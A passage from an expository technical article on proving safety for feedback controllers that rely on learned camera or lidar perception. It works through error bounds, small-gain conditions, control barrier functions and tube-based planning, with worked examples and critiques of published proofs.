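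Lemma 3.1 can survive a small jump, but Proposition 3.2 cannot survive any, because it needs a finite L. The lemma's trouble is with jumps close to a training state. A jump of 2 cm at a distance of half a metre requires a slope of only 0.04, but at 1 cm it requires a slope of 2. Collecting more data makes this worse, since some training state will then lie nearer the jump. Digital images guarantee tiny jumps everywhere, because each pixel has a limited number of brightness levels. A simple repair is to allow a fixed offset J:

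‖e(x) − e(x_d)‖ ≤ J + S ‖x − x_d‖

The same proof of the lemma works with J added to the error bound. But J must then be determined, and sampling can underestimate it for the same reason that it underestimates S.

### Learning the perception map from a second, noisy sensor

Dean and Recht instead derive the error bound from the way they build the perception map. Their observation depends only on m measured components of the state, v = Cx, so y = q(v). During training, a second sensor measures v directly, with independent errors of mean zero and size at most σ. The aim is to learn a perception map that estimates v more accurately than this simple but noisy sensor.

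The bad band around 8 m showed that a low average error does not rule out failure, and Dean and Recht prove that a single bad point can cause it. In their example, the system is unstable, and the perception map is exact on an interval except at one point. The map returns zero at that point and everywhere outside the interval. A suitable sequence of waypoints brings the system to the bad point, the controller then pushes the state out of the interval, and the state grows without limit. Random test data would include that point with probability zero.

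Their perception map averages over similar images. Given a new observation y, it looks up all training images within a distance b of y and returns a weighted average of what the second sensor reported for them. Let s be the sum of the weights, each of which lies between 0 and 1. The guarantee rests on two continuity assumptions:

- Moving the system by a small amount changes the observation by a limited amount, with constant L_q.
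- The sensor map has an inverse h, and similar observations come from nearby positions, with constant L_h.

These assumptions are stronger than the one in Lemma 3.1 because they apply to the sensor map itself. The lidar corner violates the first, and the bare corridor violates the second because two places in it produce the same scan. Dean and Recht consider the second reasonable for a camera in surroundings with enough visual features.

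The error then has two parts. Every image in the average lies within b of y, so its true position is within L_h b of the right answer, and so is the average of those positions. The noise partly cancels. For a fixed y, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖e‖ ≤ L_h b + (σ/√s) √ln(m²√s/δ)

Suppose L_h b = 0.1 m, σ = 1 m, s = 400, m = 2 and δ = 0.01. The second term is 0.05 × √(ln 8000) = 0.15 m, so the total is 0.25 m, a quarter of the worst error of the sensor that supplied the labels. Everything in the formula except L_h can be read off the data. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) uses a simpler version of this bound to motivate the error model for its controller.

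A controller running indefinitely meets infinitely many observations, so a bound for one fixed y falls short. Dean and Recht extend it to a whole region, in which each component of v is at most r in size, by spreading the training data evenly. Their procedure resets the system, picks a random target in a larger region, drives there using the noisy sensor, records one image with its reading, and starts again. After T rounds, under some conditions on b and T, the error throughout the region is with probability at least 1 − δ no more than

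L_h b + (σ/T^(1/4)) (√2 L_q r/b)^(m/4) (√(m ln(T²/δ)) + 1)

A small b keeps the first term small but raises the second, because it leaves fewer images to average. Ignoring the logarithm, the two terms balance when b is proportional to T^(−1/(m+4)). The error bound then shrinks at that rate, and so does the excess cost of the closed loop over one with perfect perception.

The guaranteed bound on the error shrinks slowly as data is added. Halving it takes 2^(m+4) times as much data, which is 64 times for m = 2 and 1,024 times for m = 6. Cutting it to a tenth takes a million times as much for m = 2. Actual errors may fall faster.

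Sampling evenly also requires data from outside the region the guarantee covers. To cover a region of radius r, the theorem requires targets drawn from a region of radius √2 r. For the taxiing aircraft, a guarantee out to the runway's edge at 10 m would need images from as far out as 14.1 m, on the grass. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real runway the engineers would have to either accept a guarantee out to about 7 m or tow the aircraft onto the grass to collect the images.

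In their experiments, Dean and Recht used a less demanding scheme, recording about 2,000 images while the vehicle moved in circles. A simulated drone, looking down from 40 m, covered a ring between 35 and 45 m from the centre. It could then follow an ellipse with half-axes of 38 and 40 m. With a half-axis of 32 m, the path left the ring, the errors grew, and the drone became permanently lost, although its estimates briefly recovered. A simulated car failed on a path that stayed inside its ring. Its camera pointed in the direction of travel, so the image depended on heading as well as position, and the recorded circles included too few headings at each position.

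## The assumption that the system stays near its training data

The slope bound limits the perception error only within a distance r of a training state. The controller has to keep the system that close, but it acts on estimates that contain the error. The argument is therefore circular, because the system stays near its training data only while the error is already small. The simulated drone that followed too narrow an ellipse strayed too far from its training data for the bound to apply.

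A good score on test images doesn't show that the system will stay near its training data, because the steering affects which images the camera records. Dean and colleagues address this by limiting how strongly the feedback loop amplifies a deviation. Suppose each extra metre from the data adds at most S metres of perception error, and each metre of perception error moves the system by at most G metres. Each pass around the loop then multiplies a deviation by at most SG. If SG is below 1, the successive additions shrink and their sum stays finite. Control theorists call this a small-gain argument.

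### From errors to displacements

The method needs linear dynamics that the engineers know, although later methods, such as the one in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, handle nonlinear ones:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + H wₜ

Here w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a change of target. The controller must be linear too, so each action is a weighted sum of the estimates up to that time. The sensor map can be arbitrarily complicated, because it enters the loop only through the error e. The state is then a weighted sum of past disturbances and past errors:

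xₜ = Σₛ [Φ_xw(s) H wₜ₋ₛ + Φ_xe(s) eₜ₋ₛ], with s running from 1 to t

The starting state counts as the first disturbance. The matrices Φ are the system responses. Φ_xe(s) converts a perception error from s steps ago into the displacement it causes now.

Take a system with one state variable, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ, and the controller uₜ = −k(xₜ + eₜ). Substituting one into the other gives

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − k) xₜ − k eₜ + wₜ

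With k = 0.5, an error of 1 m displaces the next state by −0.5 m, the one after by −0.25 m, then by −0.125 m, and so on. The sizes of these displacements add up to 1 m. This total is the gain G = ‖Φ_xe‖, the farthest that errors of at most 1 m can push the state. For several state variables, G is the largest total obtained by summing the absolute values of a row's entries over all s.

In this example G is 1 for every k between 0 and 1, because a controller that drives the estimate to zero leaves the system displaced by exactly the error. Unstable systems have higher gains. If the first term is a·xₜ with a > 1, then G = k/(1 − |a − k|). The lowest value of G is a, reached at k = a, so engineers can't make G as small as they like, even with a perfect computer.

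They could pick a controller and then compute its gain, but the gain depends on the controller in a complicated way, as the formula for G suggests. Wang, Matni and Doyle (2016), in *A System Level Approach to Controller Synthesis*, reverse the order. They choose the responses first and recover the controller afterwards. Some stabilising controller can achieve a given set of stable responses exactly when the responses satisfy certain linear equations, one of which is

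Φ_xe(s + 1) = A Φ_xe(s) + B Φ_ue(s)

where Φ_ue is the response of the actions to the errors. A cap on G is a convex constraint on the responses, and as Anderson, Doyle and colleagues (2019) show in *System Level Synthesis*, adding convex constraints leaves a convex set. A solver that minimises a convex cost over such a set can't get stuck at a choice that is only locally best. The approach goes by the name of system level synthesis. In principle it involves infinitely many matrices; Dean and colleagues force the responses to zero after 200 steps to get a problem of finite size.

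### Joining the two bounds

Let x_d be the training state chosen for comparison with the system's state x at each time step. Let ‖x − x_d‖ and ‖e‖ be the largest distance between the two states and the largest perception error at any time. Let n (no longer the number of state variables) be the largest distance that would remain if perception were perfect. Engineers can compute a bound on n in advance from the dynamics and the size of the disturbances.

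Lemma 4.1 of Dean and colleagues follows from splitting the state into its two sources:

x − x_d = (Φ_xw H w − x_d) + Φ_xe e

The bracket has size n and the last term has size at most G‖e‖, so

‖x − x_d‖ ≤ n + G‖e‖

The slope bound supplies the opposite direction. If R₀ is the largest error at any training state, and the system stays within r of x_d, then

‖e‖ ≤ S‖x − x_d‖ + R₀

Putting the second inequality into the first gives

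‖x − x_d‖ ≤ n + G(S‖x − x_d‖ + R₀)

(1 − SG)‖x − x_d‖ ≤ n + G R₀

and, if SG < 1,

‖x − x_d‖ ≤ (n + G R₀)/(1 − SG)

This distance must not exceed r, because the slope bound doesn't reach any farther. Rearranging for G yields the condition of Theorem 4.2:

G ≤ (1 − n/r)/(S + R₀/r)

Finally, the distance goes back into the slope bound:

‖e‖ ≤ S(n + G R₀)/(1 − SG) + R₀

= (Sn + SG R₀ + R₀ − SG R₀)/(1 − SG)

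= (Sn + R₀)/(1 − SG)

The December 2019 version of the paper prints this last bound with n + R₀ in the numerator, without the factor S, and Dean's doctoral thesis, *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems* (2021), repeats it. The paper's own inequalities show that the factor belongs there. If S is below 1, the printed bound is true but looser than necessary, while for S above 1 it can be too low. With S = 2, G = 0.2, n = 0.3 and R₀ = 0, it gives an error of 0.5, but the two inequalities allow 1.0. The printed bound can't be too low in the one-variable systems above, because G is at least 1 there and the condition keeps S below 1.

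The derivation also has a gap that the printed proof doesn't close. It uses the slope bound, which holds only within r of the data, to prove that the system stays within r of the data. Induction over time closes the gap. Let γ be the error bound (Sn + R₀)/(1 − SG). An error takes at least one step to reach the state, so xₜ depends only on errors before time t. Suppose none of those errors exceeded γ. Then xₜ is within n + Gγ of its training state. This equals the distance bound above, which is at most r, so the slope bound applies at time t and the new error is at most S(n + Gγ) + R₀ = γ. The induction can start at the first step because there are no earlier errors.

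### What the condition costs

If R₀ = 0.05 m, r = 1 m, n = 0.3 m and S = 0.26 (the value from the sampling procedure, including its safety margin), the limit on G is 0.7/0.31 = 2.26. A controller with G = 2 meets this limit, and the system then stays within 0.4/0.48 = 0.83 m of its training states, with a perception error of at most 0.128/0.48 = 0.27 m. Repeatedly using the distance bound to compute the error bound, and the error bound to update the distance bound, gives the same result. The distance bound starts at 0.3 m, rises to 0.56, 0.69 and 0.76 m, and levels off at 0.83 m.

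| Slope S | Limit on G | Distance if G = 2 | Error if G = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (largest observed slope) | 2.80 | 0.67 m | 0.18 m |
| 0.26 (with margin) | 2.26 | 0.83 m | 0.27 m |
| 0.40 (Lipschitz constant) | 1.56 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 0.50 | 1.27 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

In the last row SG = 1, and the distance bound goes from 0.3 m to 0.7 m to 1.1 m, which is outside the region. If the true slope is 0.5 and sampling missed the steep part, an engineer will compute 0.83 m and have no warning that the figure is wrong. In the thesis, Dean treats S as an assumption about the problem and drops the step that estimates it, arguing that the estimate requires extra assumptions that are no more natural than assuming S itself.

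More training data along the planned route lowers n, which raises the limit on G. At n = 0.1 m, the limit rises to 2.90. But extra data doesn't necessarily lower S, which depends on the sensor and the perception map.

The guarantee has no time limit, so it provides the invariant set that such a proof requires. To prove that a vehicle stays on a runway, an engineer must still check that every state within 0.83 m of the training path is on the runway, which is easy if the path is the centreline.

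If the data are dense enough that a single bound ε holds for the error throughout a region, the argument doesn't need to account for how fast the error grows with distance from the data. It only needs the system to stay inside the region. Dean's thesis shows that it will if the region extends past the farthest point the system would reach with perfect perception by ε times the gain from errors to the measured part of the state. With a gain of 2 and the 0.25 m error from the averaging method, that margin is half a metre.

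### Designing a controller that meets the condition

In their main application, Dean and colleagues have a vehicle follow a series of waypoints. Successive waypoints are at most Δ apart, and each lies within r_ref of the training data. If T is the gain from changes of waypoint to tracking error, then

n ≤ ΔT + r_ref

and the condition of Theorem 4.2 becomes

(S + R₀/r) G + (Δ/r) T + r_ref/r ≤ 1

The sum of the three terms must stay within a fixed limit. The values Δ = 0.05 m, T = 4 and r_ref = 0.1 m give the n = 0.3 m used above. With G = 2, the terms add up to 0.62 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.92, just inside the limit. If the vehicle moves twice as fast with the same time between waypoints, Δ becomes 0.1 m and the total rises to 1.12. The engineers must then reduce G to 1.61 without raising T, which may not be possible. Both gains come from responses that have to satisfy the same linear equations, so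 they can't both be made arbitrarily small. A controller that reacts less to the camera tends to follow its waypoints less closely.

Meeting the condition keeps the tracking cost finite, but the cost may still be large. The full design procedure therefore minimises the worst-case cost under errors of size γ, while requiring γ to be at least as large as the error bound. The problem is convex for a fixed γ, so the procedure solves it for a range of values and keeps the best solution. It uses the printed bound, without the factor S, so in the worked example it plans for an error of 0.73 m when 0.27 m would be enough. The controller may therefore be more cautious than the theorem requires.

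### Whether a weaker condition would do

Small-gain conditions are often considered too conservative because they assume that every error pushes in the worst direction. Dean and colleagues show in Proposition 4.4 that, for a restricted class of systems, no better proof could relax their condition.

The task in the proposition is to bring the state to zero and keep it there. Zero is a training state with no perception error, so n and R₀ vanish and the condition reduces to SG < 1. The class consists of systems in which some constant perception error displaces the state as far as any varying error of the same size could. If such a system uses the controller that is optimal without a limit on G, there is a smooth error function with slope bound S = 1/G under which the state does not settle at zero.

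The one-variable system with k = 0.5 belongs to this class because all its displacements have the same sign. Its gain is 1, so the harmful error function has a slope of magnitude 1, and e(x) = −x is one such function. The estimate is then x − x = 0 at every state, which is the always-zero perception map that passed every pixel-robustness test. The controller never acts, and the system stays where it is. If the error is e(x) = −0.9x instead, the estimate is a tenth of the true value and the state returns to zero, but slowly. The general proof uses a linear error function too, and places one eigenvalue of the closed loop on the boundary between stable and unstable. Dean and colleagues also work through a vehicle example in which the perception map estimates both position and velocity. The harmful error there depends only on position.

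Systems outside the class can have the same limit. With k = 1.5 the controller overcorrects, the displacements alternate in sign, and G is 3, although a constant error displaces the state by only the size of the error. The proposition doesn't apply here, but an error of e(x) = x/3 makes the next state exactly −x, so the state alternates between x and −x forever.

The result is narrower than the paper's heading "Necessity of robustness" suggests. It shows that, for these systems, no weaker condition on S and G alone works for every error function. A particular network may still work well without meeting the condition. Suppose a perception map triples every distance, so that e(x) = 2x and S = 2. With k = 0.5, SG is 2, twice the limit. The next state is x − 1.5x = −0.5x, so the distance to zero halves at every step, as it does with perfect perception. An engineer who knows the direction of the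 errors as well as their size can therefore accept networks that fail the condition in Theorem 4.2. The proposition also does not cover the parts of the condition that involve r, n and R₀.

### Experiments in simulation

Dean and colleagues tested controllers with and without the cap on G in two settings. In the simpler one, a blurry white circle moved across a black background in 64 × 64 pixel images, and a linear function of the pixels estimated the circle's position. The other used 800 × 600 pixel dashboard-camera images from CARLA, with two perception maps. One was a neural network with a single convolutional layer, trained on about 30,000 images. The other was visual odometry, with stored images from one recorded run of 200 points.

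The vehicle had the same dynamics in both settings. Its position changed by a tenth of its velocity at each step, the action was added to the velocity, and the two axes were independent. Dean's thesis calls this a hovercraft model. The pictures come from a road, but the vehicle can slide sideways, unlike a car. To collect training data, the researchers gave a controller the true state and had it follow the reference path with random offsets of up to 0.1, so the data formed a narrow tube around the path.

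They compared two standard designs, LQG and ℒ₁ control. LQG combines a Kalman filter with linear feedback and minimises an average squared cost under random noise. ℒ₁ control minimises the worst-case deviation under bounded noise. Each design had a nominal version, which treated the perception error as ordinary noise, and a robust version, which added the condition of Theorem 4.2.

For all three perception maps, the robust controllers kept the system in a bounded neighbourhood of the training data over 200 runs. The nominal controllers let it drift away until perception failed. On a poster about the same work, Dean and colleagues report that nominal control failed less often with visual odometry than with the neural network, which they relate to the different slopes of the two error functions. That fits the theory, in which a lower S allows a larger G.

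The comparison is good evidence that ignoring the circle is dangerous. Nominal ℒ₁ control is already designed for the worst case, and it failed because it assumed the size of the errors didn't depend on the state. The experiments are weaker evidence for the guarantee itself. The plots show the median and quartiles of the tracking error, so a quarter of the runs, 50 for each controller, lie above the plotted range, whereas the theorem is about the worst run. The paper's text also gives no values for S, R₀ or r, which are needed to compare the observed distances with the bound. The safe runs don't settle the researchers' worry that failed matches break the smoothness assumption for visual odometry, because matching may not have failed on this path. The paper's experiments are all simulations, though Dean mentions an implementation on a one-tenth-scale car in the abstract of a talk.

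### Near in state, different in conditions

The theorem defines nearness as distance between states. Rain, dusk or fresh paint can change every image even when the vehicle drives exactly where it drove in training. In that case ‖x − x_d‖ is zero and the bound allows an error of only R₀. Images could not change this way in the CARLA tests, because the simulator produced each image from position and heading alone.

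Suppose a crew repaints the runway centreline 1 m to one side, and the network follows the paint. Every estimate of d is now wrong by about 1 m. This shift is nearly the same at every state, so the error varies as smoothly as before, and the aircraft starts its run at a state in its training data. Both assumptions of the theorem therefore seem to hold. But R₀, which engineers measured with the old paint, has changed. The controller steers the aircraft 1 m over to the new line, although the calculated bound on the error is still 0.27 m.

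Dean and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in a footnote, the extension to noise with a bounded response. Besides pixel noise, their examples include changes in the brightness curve and small occlusions. In symbols, let ξ be the conditions in training and ξ′ those in operation, and let J be the largest change in the estimate at any state near the data:

‖p(q(x, ξ′)) − p(q(x, ξ))‖ ≤ J

The true value Cx is the same on both sides and cancels. The error bound becomes S‖x − x_d‖ + R₀ + J, and the whole derivation holds with R₀ + J in place of R₀.

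The extension is sound, but a bounded response is not enough. J also has to be small. With G = 2 and the other numbers as before, the condition requires

0.3 + 2(0.05 + J) ≤ 0.48

so J can be at most 0.04 m. A change of weather that shifts the estimates by 5 cm voids the guarantee. Reducing G to 1 raises the allowance to 0.39 m, which still wouldn't cover the repainted line. The footnote also offers no way to find J. The sampling procedure for S moves the camera from state to state and leaves the conditions alone, so it yields no information about dusk. Robustness to pixel noise doesn't help either, because a moved line is not pixel noise.

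One could turn the conditions into state variables. The position along the runway is a condition when the state is only d and θ, but once it is added to the state, the theorem requires training images within r of every position the aircraft passes. The height of the sun could be added in the same way. The controller cannot change it, so its whole distance from the training data goes into n, and a system trained only at noon fails the theorem's condition by evening. The theorem then correctly shows that the engineers need images from the evening. However, each added variable multiplies the number of samples needed, and for a change such as a repainted road, nobody knows in advance which variable to add.

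A system can also measure nearness between images while it runs. The averaging method of Dean and Recht does part of this, because it looks for training images within a distance b of the new one and can report when it finds none. Dean's thesis gives b for the simulated car as about 16,700, measured over all 360,000 colour values of a 300 × 400 image. Dimming an image by 30 brightness levels out of 255 moves it by 30 × √360,000 = 18,000. This is more than b, so if the undimmed view from the same spot were the only possible match, the method could report that it found none. A repainted line that changes 1% of the values by 150 levels moves the image by only 150 × √3,600 = 9,000. The method would still accept the old view from that spot as a match and return a position that may be wrong because of the new paint.

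## Carrying the error bound into nonlinear control

The small-gain theorem of Dean and colleagues requires linear dynamics. Even the taxiing aircraft is nonlinear, because its distance from the centreline changes at a rate that depends on the sine of its heading. A bound on the perception error is still useful, but engineers need another way to work out what errors of that size can do. They can check the safety condition at every moment with a margin added for the errors, or compute in advance how far the errors could push the machine off a planned path.

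### A safety margin at every moment

A barrier function h (no longer the inverse of the sensor map) gives every state a number, which is zero or positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. For a machine that must not hit a wall, h could be the remaining distance to the wall. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* applies the idea to dynamics of the form

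ẋ = f(x) + B(x) u

where the dot means rate of change. The value of h then changes at the rate

ḣ = h₀(x) + h₁(x)·u

The term h₀ comes from the machine's own motion, and h₁ is the effect of the action. The controller may choose any action for which

h₀(x) + h₁(x)·u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the safe set α(h) is large, so h may fall quickly. At the edge α(h) is zero, so h cannot fall at all and the machine never crosses. The safe set is therefore invariant, and the guarantee has no time limit. A safety filter adds this rule to an existing controller by replacing each proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies the inequality.

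With a camera, the controller has only the estimate x̂ = x + e, where ‖e‖ ≤ ε. Write c(x, u) for the left-hand side of the inequality. The controller can compute c(x̂, u), but safety depends on c(x, u). If h₀, h₁ and α(h) have Lipschitz constants L₀, L₁ and L_α as functions of the state, the two values differ by at most ε(L₀ + L_α + L₁‖u‖). It is therefore enough to require

c(x̂, u) ≥ ε (L₀ + L_α + L₁‖u‖)

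If some action always meets this stricter condition, h is a measurement-robust control barrier function. The margin grows with the size of the action because an error in the state estimate also makes the effect of the action uncertain. The three constants are easier to find than the Lipschitz constant of a perception error because they describe the dynamics and the chosen barrier function, which the engineers know.

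As an example, take a machine whose speed is its action, ẋ = u, with a wall at x = 0 and a perception error of at most 0.2 m. The safe set is x ≥ 0, so h(x) = x, and the simplest choice of α is α(h) = h. Then h₀ is 0 and h₁ is 1 everywhere, which makes L₀ and L₁ zero, and L_α is 1. The condition becomes u + x̂ ≥ 0.2, or

u ≥ −x̂ + 0.2

Suppose the machine is touching the wall and the estimate is 0.2 m too high. Without the margin, the rule u ≥ −x̂ would let it drive into the wall at 0.2 m/s. With the margin, u must be at least zero. If the estimate is instead 0.2 m too low, the rule with the margin becomes u ≥ −x + 0.4, and a machine that starts farther out can't come closer to the wall than 0.4 m, which is twice the error bound.

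The theorem puts no limit on the size of the action. In the example, at the wall with an estimate of −0.2 m, the rule requires 0.4 m/s. If the motor can reach only 0.3 m/s, no available action satisfies the rule. The paper also gives a relaxed filter that can violate the inequality, with a large penalty in its objective. This filter always returns an action, but it doesn't necessarily keep the machine safe.

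Even with unlimited actions, a solution exists only if ε is smaller than at least one of two quantities:

‖h₁(x̂)‖ / L₁  and  (h₀(x̂) + α(h(x̂))) / (L₀ + L_α)

Either the action has a strong and predictable effect on h, or the machine would stay safe for the moment with no action. Engineers can use this condition to decide where to collect images. For the averaging method of Dean and Recht, the error bound is the sum of a fixed part and σ/√N, where N is the number of training states near x. With σ = 1 m and a fixed part of 0.1 m, a state that tolerates an error of 0.2 m needs more than 100 training states nearby, and one that tolerates 0.15 m needs more than 400.

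The barrier approach avoids the circular argument about staying near the data because its theorem assumes that the error bound ε holds at every safe state. The training images must therefore cover the whole safe set, including its edges. The theorem also assumes that one observation determines the whole state, but a single sharp image does not determine speed.

The researchers tested the filter on a simulated Segway whose safe set limits the pitch angle and pitch rate. In one test, they shifted the measured pitch angle by a constant 0.2. In the other, a regression model trained on 800 images estimated position and pitch from the images of a fixed virtual camera. In both tests, the ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the filter with a margin for ε = 0.2 kept it inside. The largest error in the camera run that stayed safe was 0.201, just above the assumed bound, so the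 theorem did not strictly cover that run.

### Tubes around a planned path

Chou and colleagues drop the requirement that one image determine the whole state. Their perception map estimates only the components that an image shows, such as position and heading, and an observer works out the rest. The observer is a filter in continuous time, with the nonlinear dynamics in place of a linear model:

rate of change of x̂ = f(x̂) + Bu + K [p(y, ξ) − C x̂]

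If the observer's speed estimate is wrong, its predicted position drifts away from the perceived one, and the correction reduces the errors in both speed and position. The perception map here has a second input, ξ, which holds the positions of the obstacles in the car experiment.

The method relies on contraction, the property that two runs of the same system from different starting states approach each other exponentially. The researchers look for a metric, a way of measuring distance that may weight some directions more than others, in which the gap always closes at some minimum rate. They can search for one by convex optimisation if the dynamics are polynomial and of moderate dimension. One metric yields a controller that pulls the true state towards the planned one at rate λ_c, and another yields an observer that pulls the estimate towards the true state at rate λ_e.

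Let d_c be the distance between the planned and true states, and d_e the distance between the true state and the estimate. With a perception error of at most ε, they obey

ḋ_c ≤ −λ_c d_c + μ d_e + w_c

ḋ_e ≤ −λ_e d_e + ν ε + w_e

where w_c and w_e collect the effects of disturbances and sensor noise. The constant μ limits how much a wrong estimate can weaken the controller, and ν converts perception error into estimation error. Solving the two inequalities forward from the start of a plan gives an upper limit on d_c and d_e at every moment. The states within that limit on d_c form a tracking tube around the plan.

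For the car in the experiments, λ_c is 2.5 and μ is 3.28, so a lasting estimation error of size d_e increases the tracking error by at most 3.28/2.5 ≈ 1.3 times d_e. For the quadrotor, the factor is 3.6/0.8 = 4.5.

Chou and colleagues offer three ways to obtain ε. A single constant for the whole region sufficed for the quadrotor, where they put it at 0.008. A tighter bound extends Lemma 3.1 of Dean and colleagues to every state in the tube, with a Lipschitz constant L in place of the slope bound:

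ε = eᵢ + L (‖x* − xᵢ‖ + ρ)

Here eᵢ is the error at the training state xᵢ, x* is the planned state and ρ is the radius of the tube. The lowest value over all training states applies. This bound grows with the tube, even if the true error is much the same everywhere. For wide tubes the researchers therefore use the density of the data:

ε = (largest error at any training state inside the tube) + L R

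where R is the radius of the largest ball within the training region that contains no training state.

If L is 0.4 and the error is 0.05 m at a training state 0.1 m from the plan, the distance-based bound is 0.13 m for a tube of radius 0.1 m and 0.29 m for one of radius 0.5 m. If R is 0.2 m and the worst training error in the tube is 0.08 m, the density-based bound is 0.16 m for both tubes.

The proof of the density-based bound has a gap. Suppose a machine moves along a line, with training states at 0 and 1 m, and the error falls steadily from 0.4 m at the first to zero at the second. Then L is 0.4 and R is 0.5 m. A tube from 0.01 to 1 m contains only the training state with no error, so the formula gives 0.2 m, although the error at 0.01 m is almost 0.4 m. R is defined using only balls that fit entirely inside the region, so a state at the edge of the tube can be farther than R from every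 training state in it. A sound version would define R as the greatest distance from any state in the region to its nearest training state, and would include the errors at training states within R of the tube. In the car experiment L is 0.024 and R is 0.69, so LR is only 0.017 and the gap may have little numerical effect.

With the distance-based bound, the two inequalities are coupled, since a wider tube allows a larger perception error, which widens the tube again. If both metrics measure ordinary distance, the tube's width levels off only when μνL is less than λ_cλ_e. This condition plays the same role as SG < 1 in the linear theorem. A plan of limited length does not need it, because the tube can keep widening as long as it reaches the goal before it touches an obstacle.

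The planner builds a tree of candidate paths by trying random actions and computes the tubes for each extension. It keeps an extension only if the tracking tube avoids every obstacle and the possible states and estimates stay in the trusted domain. This is the region where the training data cover the visible components of the state and both the controller and the observer contract. The theorem then guarantees that the machine reaches its goal without a collision if all the estimated constants are valid. If three independent estimates are each valid with probability 0.95, all three are valid with probability 0.86.

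Simulations compared the planner with versions that ignored the trusted domain or assumed perfect state estimates. Each cell below gives the number of runs in which the state left its tracking tube, then, after the slash, the number in which the estimate left its own tube.

| System | State variables | Runs | Full method | Trusted domain ignored | Estimation error ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
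| Car | 4 | 150 | 0 / 0 | 90 / 101 | 60 / no tube |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 150 | 0 / 0 | 61 / 76 | 142 / no tube |
| Arm holding an object | 17 | 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 44 | not tested |

The car used 48 × 48 images with colour and depth, and the quadrotor used 48 × 48 colour images. The arm used 80 × 80 images to determine the orientation of a rubber duck in its gripper to within 0.1 radians on each of three angles. It succeeded in all 100 runs. When it stayed still and ran the same observer for the same time, it succeeded in 7 runs, because it could not move the duck to where the perception error was smaller.

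These results are strong evidence for using the trusted domain, since the planner that ignored it used the same perception map, controller and observer. They are weaker evidence about a robot in unfamiliar surroundings, because both the collision check and the car's perception map receive the obstacle positions. The network only has to locate the car on a map that is already correct. If someone moves an obstacle without updating ξ, the planner checks for collisions in the wrong place and the network receives a false input. The researchers list this requirement as a limitation, along with the need for noise-free training labels. Noisy labels would make two nearly identical states appear to have different errors, so L would have no finite value.

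### Choosing the route and the feedback together

Chou and colleagues fix the controller first and then look for a route whose tubes fit. *VISION-SLS*, from April 2026, optimises both at once. It takes features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, and learns a small network that reduces them to a few numbers p(y). It also learns the matrix C, so that Cx predicts these numbers from the state. Training rewards both a close match and a C that allows the whole state to be recovered from these numbers over several steps. Without the second term, the learned numbers could be easy to predict but useless for control.

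A polynomial b(x) then bounds each component of the error p(y) − Cx. The bound is low where the camera has a good view and high where something blocks the view. The optimiser chooses a planned path and feedback gains together, using system level synthesis on the dynamics linearised around that path. A bound on the linearisation error accounts for the curvature the linear model leaves out.

For each limit on the state or action, the optimiser adds up the worst effect of every disturbance and perception error so far. Suppose one coordinate must stay below 2 m, the planned value is 1.5 m, disturbances can add 0.2 m, and each metre of perception error can add 2 m. If b is 0.1 m, the worst case is 1.9 m and the plan passes. If b is 0.2 m, the worst case is 2.1 m, and the optimiser must change the path or the feedback. The bounds on perception and linearisation error depend on how far the machine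 may stray, so the optimiser must also find tube radii that are consistent with the errors they allow.

A longer route with a better view can therefore beat a direct one. In the car test, an overhead camera observed a parking lot with a nearly opaque patch over the middle. *VISION-SLS* steered around the patch, while a planner that assumed perfect observations spent longer under it.

The car experiment comprised 750 simulated runs of 30 steps each. *VISION-SLS* reached the goal without a collision in 98.53% of them and broke a constraint in 1.6%. The planner that assumed perfect observations broke a constraint in 6.53% of runs, and a planner that sought out good views but left no safety margin did so in 55.87%. On a quadrotor with ten state variables and an onboard camera, neither *VISION-SLS* nor the planner that assumed perfect observations had any violations, so the only advantage of *VISION-SLS*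 in this test was in the size of the tubes. The method was also safe in every run on lidar data from a small racing car with 64 range readings.

A physical TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, drove through an office three times using its onboard camera and stayed inside its tubes each time. This is encouraging, but three successes in three runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63%. The paper's most complex machine, a simulated humanoid with 59 state variables that performs a backflip, received joint angles and body pose directly, so that test shows that the optimiser can handle a large state but provides no evidence about control from images.

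### What "empirically calibrated" does to the guarantee

*VISION-SLS* proves that no run can break a constraint if the error bound b(x) holds for every state and every deviation within the tube, and if similar assumptions about the dynamics hold. The calibration does not establish that the bound always holds, because the fitted curve may lie below some of the errors, even at sampled states.

The bound fitted with 50 calibration points covered 91.4% of the errors at 500 random states. With either 500 or 1,500 calibration points, it covered 99%. If each frame of a 30-step run had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the bound, only 74% of runs would satisfy the assumption throughout. The true share could be higher or lower, because frames on a real run are not independent and the optimiser can steer the system towards states that random sampling rarely visits.

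A single error above the bound need not cause a violation, because the tube allows for the worst error at every step and actual errors seldom combine that way. This may explain why far fewer than a quarter of the car runs failed. Still, 12 of the 750 runs (1.6%) failed, and if the proposition's assumptions held, none should have. In those runs, either at least one assumption did not hold or the numerical solution was wrong. The perception bound is one plausible cause. The optimiser is another, since the plan described for the car used all 20 permitted iterations.

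The "robust constraint satisfaction guarantees under calibrated uncertainty bounds" in the paper's abstract are therefore conditional. The proof shows that a run is safe if the bound is valid, but the bound itself has only been tested on samples. The paper reports that moving to a new environment only requires refitting b, and that 50 images already give high coverage. However, a bound that misses 8.6% of sampled errors falls well short of the valid bound that the proposition assumes.

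### A margin that grows on unfamiliar observations

All these bounds come from data that resemble the training data. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, try to adjust the margin when the observation is unfamiliar. They keep the measurement-robust barrier condition but replace the fixed ε with

ε(y) = ‖φ‖ · Unc(y)

where Unc(y) is an uncertainty score that a program computes from the observation alone. For each component of the state, φ contains the largest ratio of actual error to score in a set of calibration data. If φ has length 2 and the score is 0.1, the margin is 0.2. When the score triples, so does the margin.

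They tried two scores. The first is the variance of the estimates from a deep ensemble, which is several networks trained from different random starting coefficients. The second, SCOD, uses only one trained network and compares the curvature of its training loss at the new input with the curvature over the training data.

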